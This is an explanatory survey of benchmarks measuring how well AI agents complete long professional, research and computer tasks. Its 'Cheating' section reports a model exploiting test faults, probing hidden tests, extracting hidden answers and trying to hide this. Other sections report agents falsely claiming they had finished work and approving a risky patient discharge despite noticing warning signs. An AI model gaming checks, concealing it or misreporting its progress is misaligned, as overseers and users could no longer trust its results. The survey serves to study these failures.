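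In the other judgement task that Newsroom America describes, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Once people have rated a set of arguments, a program can compare a model's ratings with theirs in seconds, so a developer could train a model on this task even though it requires judgement. It is much harder to train a model on evaluation design because every design is new, so a competent person has to read each one.

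METR had used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release, with ten business days of access and five tasks (METR, 2026). One task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of rated arguments and may be the same test. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR could not answer either question from a time horizon alone, because a research group also has to decide which experiments are worth running. METR was not paid for the evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

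The results fit the idea that agents do better where success is easy to check, but they don't isolate checkability as the cause. Designing evaluations is also rarer than programming, so models have fewer examples to learn from. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The cause is unclear there too, because answers in those fields are easy to verify and AI companies have also deliberately focused on them.

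### The gap within computing

Comparing clean and messy work within computing removes some of these differences. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. Naam estimates that models have an 80% success rate on tasks about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The METR-style horizons he extrapolates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

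Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to the code, while employees know their own code and may do the same job up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of roughly three to four times. Naam also compares the companies' data with predicted horizons, because METR's old suite could not measure models this strong. The predictions come from a general index of AI ability, and errors in them would change the ratio. The gap is probably real, but it may be several times smaller than the headline figures.

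The rest may come from differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of them: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few require conserving a limited resource or carry severe consequences for a mistake. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because much knowledge work includes well-defined pieces of programming or analysis. But the objection holds for jobs that consist mostly of coordinating with people and for irreversible decisions.

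### Paying for improvements in AI research

Some research tasks have a precise score but leave the method completely open. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

METR used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The calculation includes the cost of running the model, the human working time and the computing power for experiments, which an ordinary time horizon leaves out.

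METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

Six models then tried to beat the contest's March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. These gains would have cost roughly $2,500 and $3,750 in human work, respectively. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original.

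GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. Even when success is measured by time, an improvement is only clear if it is larger than the normal variation between runs. An agent that tries many small changes and keeps whichever gives the best time will keep some lucky results as well as real improvements. Repeating each measurement fixes this, but near the limit of what is possible, the repetitions can take more work than coming up with the idea.

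These six models are older than Opus 5.5, which METR tested in September on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest. A trial by Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and AI training services, suggests that newer models are considerably better at this kind of work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest and measures how much of the gap to the best human result each model closed. GPT-5.5 closed 8%, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed the most, at 82%.

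Fable 5 reached that result after 8.7 days. It had closed about 41% of the gap after the first day, so half of its progress came later. This later progress is possible because a reliable score lets the agent tell which changes to keep without asking anyone. The ranking is less certain because other models reached their best results in a day or less and some runs were still going.

The scaffold also made a difference. The model Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap when it used Prime Intellect's own scaffold and 46% when it used another, but the company changed its procedure during the trial, so the two runs may not be fully comparable.

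No model matched the human record. METR's agents had a harder job in one respect, because they started close to the best known result and had to find something the contestants had missed, while Prime Intellect's agents could make most of their progress by catching up with what people had already achieved.

### Cheating

An agent that can work toward a score for days can also cheat to raise it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

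The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating attempts. The Decoder reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if they all count as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours if they all count as successes. METR does not regard any of the three as a reliable measure of what the model can do.

None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right, because a run in which the agent cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. If METR records a failure, the score is too low when the agent could have solved the task, and if METR records a success, the score is too high when it couldn't have.

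The estimates differ by a factor of 24 because the suite has so few long tasks. Lee reports that the hardest ones take people about 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, therefore comes from extending the curve far beyond anything METR has tested, and changing a few scores on the longest tasks can shift it greatly. With more tasks of 50 or 100 hours, the same amount of cheating would have changed the estimate less.

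Undetected cheating may also distort the trend by inflating recent horizons more than old ones. METR's reviewers can only correct the cheating they find, and stronger models may be better at finding faults in a test that weaker models never noticed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide what it had done, but METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious its behaviour was, since more serious problems would probably have been noticed too. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

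METR thinks the instructions in the scaffold can influence a model's tendency to cheat, so the rate in METR's tests may differ from the rate in ordinary use. Anyone who accepts an agent's work because it passed a test also risks accepting work that cheated, and usually doesn't have a team of reviewers, as METR does, to check for it.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Honest work can also pass a test without being good enough to use, so a time horizon can be accurate and still misleading. In METR's August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. For tasks of the study's average length, the logistic curve predicts a success rate of about 43% at that horizon. The actual pass rate was close, at 38%, but METR staff found none of the submissions fit to merge.

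METR estimated that repairing a submission that had passed the tests would have taken about a third of the average time for a whole job, so a maintainer who started from one might have saved up to two thirds of the work. Reading the code and finding its faults would have reduced the saving. This is a plausible benefit for an assistant, but it falls short of end-to-end completion.

In METR's follow-up of March 2026, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Halving an agent's horizon for passing tests does not give its horizon for acceptable code. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches at every task length, an agent would produce acceptable patches at most 50% of the time, even on the shortest tasks, where it always passed the tests. It would then have no 50% horizon for acceptable code, however long its horizon for passing tests. The rejection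 rate is probably lower for very small repairs, where there is less to get wrong.

Better tests would catch patches that break other code or fail to fix the fault. Style and fit with the rest of the project are harder to test, because they depend on conventions that maintainers may never have written down. An agent can learn some of these conventions from the existing code, and a maintainer can explain others after rejecting the first patch.

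### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cybersecurity has long tasks whose success is unusually easy to check. An agent that has to break into a network either gains the required access or doesn't, so nobody needs to judge the quality of its work. Many intermediate steps are just as easy to check. For example, a password works or fails immediately. If checkable steps help agents finish long tasks, the effect should appear in cybersecurity.

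The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range requires a 32-step attack. In April 2026 an agent completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs, and in May the result was six of ten.

If the steps were equally hard and independent, completing all 32 of them 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing them 60% of the time would require about 98.4%. Reducing the errors per step by a little more than half would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these percentages only illustrate how a modest gain in reliability can produce a large change in the final result.

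The samples are also very small. If the agents' true success rate had been 45% in both months, chance alone would have produced a difference of at least three successes about 26% of the time. The two results show that agents can complete the whole attack, but they are weak evidence about how quickly agents are improving.

A 30% success rate would be a serious problem in most work, but it can be enough for an attacker, who may need to succeed only once. If failures have no consequences and the runs are independent, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success at the April rate and a 94% chance at the May rate. The attacker also doesn't need an expert to identify the successful attempt, because gaining access shows that it worked.

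The range's simulated network has no active defenders, so the agent loses nothing by doing something that would set off an alarm. In a well-defended company network, one careless step might alert staff, who would close the way in and watch for the next attempt, making later attempts less likely to succeed. The range therefore measures whether an agent can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended system. A range with human or software defenders would also test whether the agent can recover when the situation changes, which is a common difficulty in other kinds of work.

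## Professional and computer work scored by programs and rubrics

Most office work produces a document, a spreadsheet or a design, and something like a contract can't be tested by running it, as code can. Several teams still grade such work automatically, either by choosing tasks whose results a program can compare with an expert's or by giving an automated judge a list of yes-or-no criteria. Their tests cover many more occupations than METR's. In most of these tests, the best agents fully complete about a quarter of the tasks and often get a good part of the way through the rest.

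### Turning a finished project into a test

The broadest of these tests is Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 professionals. The professionals contributed finished projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the input files and results. The collection has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, though 323 instances still await a final quality check. An agent gets up to five hours on a virtual computer with the software for the job. A grading program then compares the agent's result with the expert's, which the agent never sees.

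Most tasks have a gate, a requirement the work must meet before the program scores its quality. In a task on programming a milling machine, for example, the cutting tool must not collide with anything. If it doesn't, the program measures how closely the machined shape matches the expert's. A single collision means a score of zero, however accurate the part is. A workshop would probably reject the work too, because a collision can wreck the machine.

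Code alone grades 93% of the published workflows. In the others, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, usually about an image or a video, and code adds up the answers. Making the grading this reliable removes much of the judgement from the tasks. For example, the guidelines for contributors rule out designing a role-playing game with monsters but allow reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The agent still has plenty to do, in software it may not know well, but it doesn't have to decide what makes a good game. Most of these tasks therefore give the agent only a goal but are not very open-ended.

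### Full passes and partial scores

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, got the best overall result on the public tasks, fully completing 24.0% of them. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, fully completed 22.0%. Both results date from about June 2026. The table splits them by difficulty tier.

| Tier | Tasks | Codex: full-pass rate | Codex: average score | Claude Code: full-pass rate | Claude Code: average score |
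|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% |

Pass rates fall from tier to tier partly because of how the tiers are defined. Near-Term contains tasks that agents could already partly complete, and Last-Exam contains the hardest tasks, none of which most agents fully pass. These zeros are therefore weak evidence of which kinds of work are beyond agents, but they leave the test room to measure better agents. The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of tiers. When Sun and colleagues ran one agent on the whole collection, it passed a larger share than on the public tasks, because the private tasks include more easy ones.

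The gap between the two kinds of score implies that Codex averaged about 43% on the easiest-tier tasks it did not complete. Someone would still have to finish all of those tasks.

Partial scores overstate what agents can complete just as much in desktop work. The XLANG Lab and its collaborators tested agents on 108 long workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). In one, an agent must claim travel expenses through an old company website. It has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and recover employee details from an earlier claim. A new email may arrive while it works and change what it should submit. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld.

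The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. A program calculates the partial score from an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so an agent can earn more than half the credit without submitting a valid claim. The same model scores 83.5% on tasks from the original OSWorld.

GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% partial credit, close to Opus 4.8, but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. It generated about a sixth as much text as Opus 4.8 and cost about $26 per task, compared with $72. This suggests that most of a workflow is fairly cheap to get right and the rest is expensive, although comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

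GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The two models' 50% time horizons on these workflows are therefore well under 45 minutes, whereas recent Claude Opus models have horizons of several hours or more on METR's software and research tasks. The gap is in line with METR's earlier finding on visual computer use, although *OSWORLD 2.0* deliberately uses workflows with features that are difficult for agents.

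Some failures also cause damage that a completion score may not capture. One agent published a software project but exposed a secret access key stored in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

### Working from a short request

Tasks in Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 generally specify what the agent should deliver, but requests from colleagues often don't. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks built around the kind of requests people send at work. The healthcare requests average 49 words, compared with 337 in GDPval, a test of office work judged by people. One request is only for "a brief document" about a case for the next "M&M", a hospital meeting on complications and deaths. The agent must work out the rest from about 20 files,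 some irrelevant or out of date, and cannot ask questions. The tasks would take a professional an estimated 14 to 17 hours on average.

An automated judge opens the finished files, redoes calculations where necessary and marks the work against a rubric that typically has about 50 criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them. On 23 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra came second with 11.6% in healthcare and 21.5% in finance. The median pass rates were 0.6% and 2.5%.

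Newer models do much better than those from a few months earlier. Claude Fable 5, which was near the top of Agents' Last Exam in June, passed only 5.6% of the healthcare attempts and 9.0% of the finance attempts. If the improvement carries over to Agents' Last Exam, its June scores already understate what the best agents can do.

The all-or-nothing rule also makes the scores understate the quality of the work. Opus 5.5 passes 37.8% in healthcare and 32.9% in finance if an attempt may miss one criterion, and 62.4% and 58.3% if it may miss a tenth of them. Whether the looser standard is fairer depends on which criteria the agent missed, because Finley and colleagues weight them all equally. In one task, an agent checks a new client's fund reports, which overstate a holding by $25.7 million. An agent could find the error, advise releasing the reports before anyone had corrected it, and still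 meet 95% of the criteria.

Errors by the judge are another problem with long rubrics. If a judge independently failed 1% of the criteria that the work met, a perfect answer to a task with 50 criteria would pass only about 60% of the time. The paper doesn't report an error rate for its judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the strict and relaxed scores comes from grading errors.

Shorter rubrics largely avoid this. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses about four criteria per task, and its judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of a sample. Teams of experienced bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing 33 sets of emails, spreadsheets and reports. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only by using those files. In 422 of them, the agent only has to reply with a message. One task is to calculate a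 company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another. The agent has to find the relevant information in someone else's project files, but the question is precise. On a sample of 96 tasks, experts who had not seen them before took about 1.4 hours per task.

Each model tried every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight models tested in January, passed 24.0% of its attempts, and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of the tasks and all eight times on 11.0%. If each attempt had an independent 23% chance of success, those figures would be 88% and almost zero. As in METR's data, most of the variation in success is between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Even with a perfect checker to pick the best of eight answers, GPT-5.2 would still fail 60% of the tasks.

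### Why agents fail

Most failures in Agents' Last Exam seem to come from the agent's decisions rather than its execution. Sun and colleagues had one model write a report on each failed run of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and a second model classify the reports by cause. In 47% of the failures, the agent took the wrong approach, usually because it chose a bad strategy or gave up early. In 31%, it lacked understanding or made something up. In the other 22%, it made an execution error, such as a bug or a file in the wrong format. These figures exclude runs that hit the time limit.

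The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, but its figures don't quite support that, since the sorting model attributed only 25% of failures to gaps in such knowledge. Its instructions were to use the "approach" category when the agent understood the field but still chose the wrong plan. The two categories are hard to tell apart, because an agent that writes a quick script instead of using the proper engineering software may not know the software, or may know it and prefer the script. The percentages are also rough, because models did all the sorting and the failures came from a single agent.

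Poor handling of screens doesn't seem to be the main obstacle here. About a third of the public tasks are meant for graphical software, and agents often did those by writing code. On the 105 tasks that an agent can attempt from the command line alone, Codex had a full-pass rate of 23.3%, almost the same as its overall rate. By comparison, it passes 82% of Terminal-Bench. Working through text and code is evidently not enough when the task is long and the agent can't see the reference result.

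In OSWorld 2.0, agents were generally good at individual actions but bad at keeping track of the whole job. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Long tasks require agents to look for errors and repair them along the way.

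DAYJOB shows how a false premise in the request can spoil otherwise competent work. In one task, a clinician asks the agent to interpret laboratory results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial paralysis. The records mention slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could be signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that the neck pain might point to a blood vessel problem, but decided not to question the diagnosis and approved the discharge.

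The same model missed the $25.7 million error in the fund reports, and a reviewer who checked only its arithmetic would not have caught the omission. The accounts listed a share price in South African cents as rand, so the holding appeared to be worth 100 times its actual value. The model found two smaller pricing errors and recommended holding the reports because of them, but stated that nothing else should prevent their release.

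### Which fields come out best

Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 by field. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at roughly 55% to 85%. Business and legal tasks came next at 50% to 55%, and education was lowest at under 25%. These scores include partial credit, so the share of tasks fully completed is lower in every field.

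The paper suggests two reasons for this order but tests neither. Models may be more capable in some fields, and their training probably included far more tool-using tasks close to programming than tasks from specialised professions. The second reason fits the theory that checkable work gets more training. It explains the result for mathematics better than the one for agriculture, unless the agricultural tasks are mostly data analysis.

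The order of the fields is also uncertain. The Full-Spectrum tier has 55 tasks for 55 fields, so a field's result there may depend on one project. Nobody matched the projects for difficulty, so a low score in education could mean that agents are bad at educational work or that contributors happened to submit hard tasks.

APEX-Agents has 160 tasks per profession, which reduces the first problem. The table gives full-pass rates for the five best models overall.

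| Model | Investment banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% |

The choice of tasks could move each of these figures by five or six percentage points either way. The differences between banking and law are therefore too small to be meaningful for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5 is probably better at banking than at law. Gemini 3 Pro did better in law, so even with enough tasks, no single ranking of professions holds for every model.

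The test's design may also help explain the good results in banking. Banking tasks have an average of 2.9 criteria and an estimated length of 1.4 hours, compared with 4.6 criteria and 2.4 hours for legal tasks. Because an agent must meet every criterion, it has fewer chances to fail in banking. Vidgen and colleagues point out that a single figure, such as a company's updated earnings, can depend on many intermediate values, so a task with few criteria can still be hard.

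In DAYJOB, 21 of the 23 models with any passes did better in finance than in healthcare, even though the finance rubrics are longer. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two exceptions. Healthcare may be harder because its rubrics contain twice the share of prohibitions, such as not recommending an operation that could make a wound worse. An agent that takes the request at face value is likely to violate them.

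The least visible problem with these tests is the work they leave out. A legal task in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam checks merger documents for consistency, which a program can grade, unlike advice to a client on whether to go ahead with the merger. If the gradable part of a profession is also the easier part for agents, a test will make the profession look more automatable than it is, and the error will be largest in jobs that are mostly judgement.

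### Running out of time and stopping too soon

An agent can also fail a long task because it stops making progress or can't tell when it has finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a broken climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. The grader gives partial credit and requires a score of 95% to pass. Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, passed 28.3% of the tasks.

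In 79% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent was still working when its 90 minutes ran out. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average scores between 10% and 35% depending on the model. In another 19%, or 124 runs, the agent stopped by itself. Only 50 runs passed, so agents that chose to stop left the job unfinished at least 71% of the time. Some of these agents had given up, but others had nearly succeeded. Seven models stopped work on the same legal task with scores between 80% and 87% and about 20 minutes left.

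In October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the time limit to three hours, repaired faults in the tests and added 31 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks, or 48.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 7 of the original 46 tasks, but it passed 14 of the 47 in the part of the new version that contains them. The extra time and the repairs probably account for most of the difference.

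The longer limit helped many models. Across all models, 42% of the successes came after the first hour and 21% after the second. But the third hour took up about half of all spending, because an agent must reprocess its whole growing history at each step. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it didn't, at list prices without discounts for repeated text. An agent that could recognise and abandon hopeless attempts would save a lot of money.

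The new version also records each time an agent claims to have finished. The software checks the claim and, if it is false, makes the agent continue. Li and colleagues found that 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. This figure exaggerates the problem, because an agent can repeat the same false claim many times in a failing run. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 such claims per failed task. Since false claims had no penalty, claiming to have finished may have been an easy way to get the result checked. The earlier version's figure of at least 71% is a better guide to how far to trust an agent that reports it is done, because stopping ended the run in that version.

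### What agents gain from feedback during a run

In the new version, the two strongest models did far better on reconstruction tasks than on the rest. In a reconstruction task, the agent has to write a program that behaves like an existing scientific or engineering tool it can't see. It gets six examples of the tool's inputs and outputs, and the grader tests the program on three hidden examples. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of the 30 reconstruction tasks and 13 of the 47 others, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 18 of the 30 and 14 of the 47. In many of the other tasks, the agent has to find faults in a broken program using only a few simple public tests.

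Both types take place on the command line and are graded by a program, but in a reconstruction task the agent can compare its work with six correct examples as often as it likes. This is some of the best evidence in these tests that agents do better when they, and not just the examiner, can check their work. It isn't conclusive, because the two types differ in other ways. The designers adjusted the original tasks until they were hard for a strong model, but generated the reconstruction tasks with a largely automatic procedure. No other model passed more than nine of the reconstruction tasks, so an agent also has to be good enough to use the examples.

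ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, studied how feedback affects agents over longer runs in *EdgeBench* (2026). The benchmark's 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematical proof and games. Agents get at least 12 hours for each task. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours. An agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a hidden judge, get back a score or a list of problems, and keep working.

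Averaged over all the tasks, the agents' scores rose with working time *t* along the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / [1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β].

*S*ₘₐₓ is the score the agent would eventually approach, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If β is 1, an agent that reaches half of *S*ₘₐₓ in two hours reaches two-thirds of it in four hours and four-fifths in eight, so each further gain takes longer. The curve has the same shape as METR's, except that it rises with the time the agent has worked, while METR's falls with the length of the task.

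The fit is extremely close, and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score for the rest of the 12 hours to within one point. This is less remarkable than it looks, because the score is the best one so far and can never go down, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out nearly all other variation. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Scores on individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, so a user can't rely on the curve to decide whether to give an agent that has been stuck for three hours another six.

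The curve also can't show how much of the improvement comes from feedback rather than extra time. *EdgeBench* reports that one continuous run does better than a series of fresh starts, which suggests that agents build on what they learn. They could be learning from the judge's replies, their own tests or both.

For a software or optimisation task, a program can run the work and return a score with almost no human effort. For the 19 office tasks, EdgeBench uses detailed rubrics that experts prepared in advance, along with several rounds of comments that imitate a client's reviews. On a new assignment, the client would have to read each draft and explain what was wrong with it, so the agent's 12 hours of independent work would also require several hours of the client's time.

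## Freelance and office work judged by people

Programs can't grade most design, animation and architecture. The best evidence on such work comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), in which people compare an agent's work with what a paid freelancer produced for the same job. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, bought samples of finished work from experienced freelancers, along with the original briefs and files, and kept 240 projects in 23 categories. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

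The agent receives the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. The Index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. It also leaves out work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming (writing code for the parts of a website that visitors never see). Agents tend to be good at programming, so this exclusion probably lowers their scores.

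### What a client would reject

Three judges independently compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

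In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with its rectangular, emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client supplies a reference picture and a table of specifications, and asks for a new 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what three agents delivered. Claude Fable 5's ring is far better than those of earlier models and looks convincing at first, but its prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, are crudely rounded. It would probably have passed a rubric that asked for a marquise stone, a 3D model and two colours of gold, but someone paying for a jewellery design would not have accepted it.

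Another client supplied an official floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom image, but made it with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface materials. The client would have approved an image that wasn't based on a usable design, and might have discovered this only when a builder asked for measurements.

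At launch, the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a piece of work. This is weak evidence that they judge borderline work consistently, because nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. When they had to say which of two agents had done better, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each pass-or-fail decision, which is enough to notice a missing file but perhaps not a wrong dimension deep inside a model.

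Defining human performance as a score of 100% would also be unfair, because a second freelancer would sometimes do noticeably worse than the first. Similarly, the maintainers in METR's study would have turned down about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch in October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The worst completed two. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic announced its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last four rows of the table come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The numbers of projects are calculated from the rates, assuming that all 240 projects count.

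| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 | Before July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | November 2026 |
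| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | November 2026 |

Press reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges had scored only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of 218 gives 16.1%, and passing 38 of 240 gives 15.8%, so the Center probably added the remaining projects later.

Both the models and the test setup changed between October and July. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* limited model use to $30 per project in its launch tests, which ran the agents in general-purpose scaffolds. In July the agents worked in their developers' own coding tools, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. They had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150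 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better working conditions. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, and since both had the July tools, that comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the model. Newer models don't always do better, though. Gemini 3 Pro came out after the launch and completed only three projects.

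The November figures need more caution, because they come from Anthropic, which developed three of the four models, and the set-up may have changed again. With 240 projects, chance in which projects were selected could move a rate near 20% by about five percentage points either way. The differences between Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore too small to rank them. Fable 5.2's jump to 41.3% is much too large to be explained by chance in the selection. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 below its highest effort setting, so more effort might have raised its score further.

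A low automation rate also makes each accepted project expensive. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project in July, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 in model use, compared with an average freelance price of roughly $600 to $630. The actual cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit, but neither figure includes the time someone would need to find the one acceptable deliverable in every six.

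### Which projects agents finish

Six successes are too few for a meaningful rate in each of 23 categories, but Mazeika and colleagues describe the kinds of work that succeeded at launch. Several were audio jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joining a voice-over to music. Others involved creating logos, advertising images, written reports and interactive charts, or collecting data from websites.

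These successes suggest that agents do not always need a checkable result. Agents sometimes made logos that judges accepted, even though no program can decide whether a logo is good. One likely reason is that an image generator can produce a logo in one step, and many different logos would satisfy the client. Similarly, the right software can separate a voice from its accompaniment in almost one step. An agent can do such work well without being able to judge it, as long as its tools are good and one attempt is usually enough.

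Architecture and game development are different because their parts have to fit together. A house must look the same from every side and match the floor plan, and a game has to work when someone plays it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking means looking, listening or interacting. A human architect can see at once that a wall is missing from the second view, but an agent that can't see this won't fix it, even if it is good at editing the model.

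Written comments from roughly 400 evaluations support this explanation. The judges described 45.6% of the agents' deliverables as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete, 17.6% as corrupted or unusable and 14.8% as inconsistent, with some having more than one fault. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other projects, a house changed its appearance between images, or drawings consisted of simple geometric shapes. Many of these faults are easy for a person to notice. The figures are for 2025 agents, and the July set-up, which added better software and a critic, should have removed some of the simplest failures.

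### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on agents succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in its July results and didn't find it. Agents did about as well, or perhaps slightly better, on projects that had taken freelancers longer.

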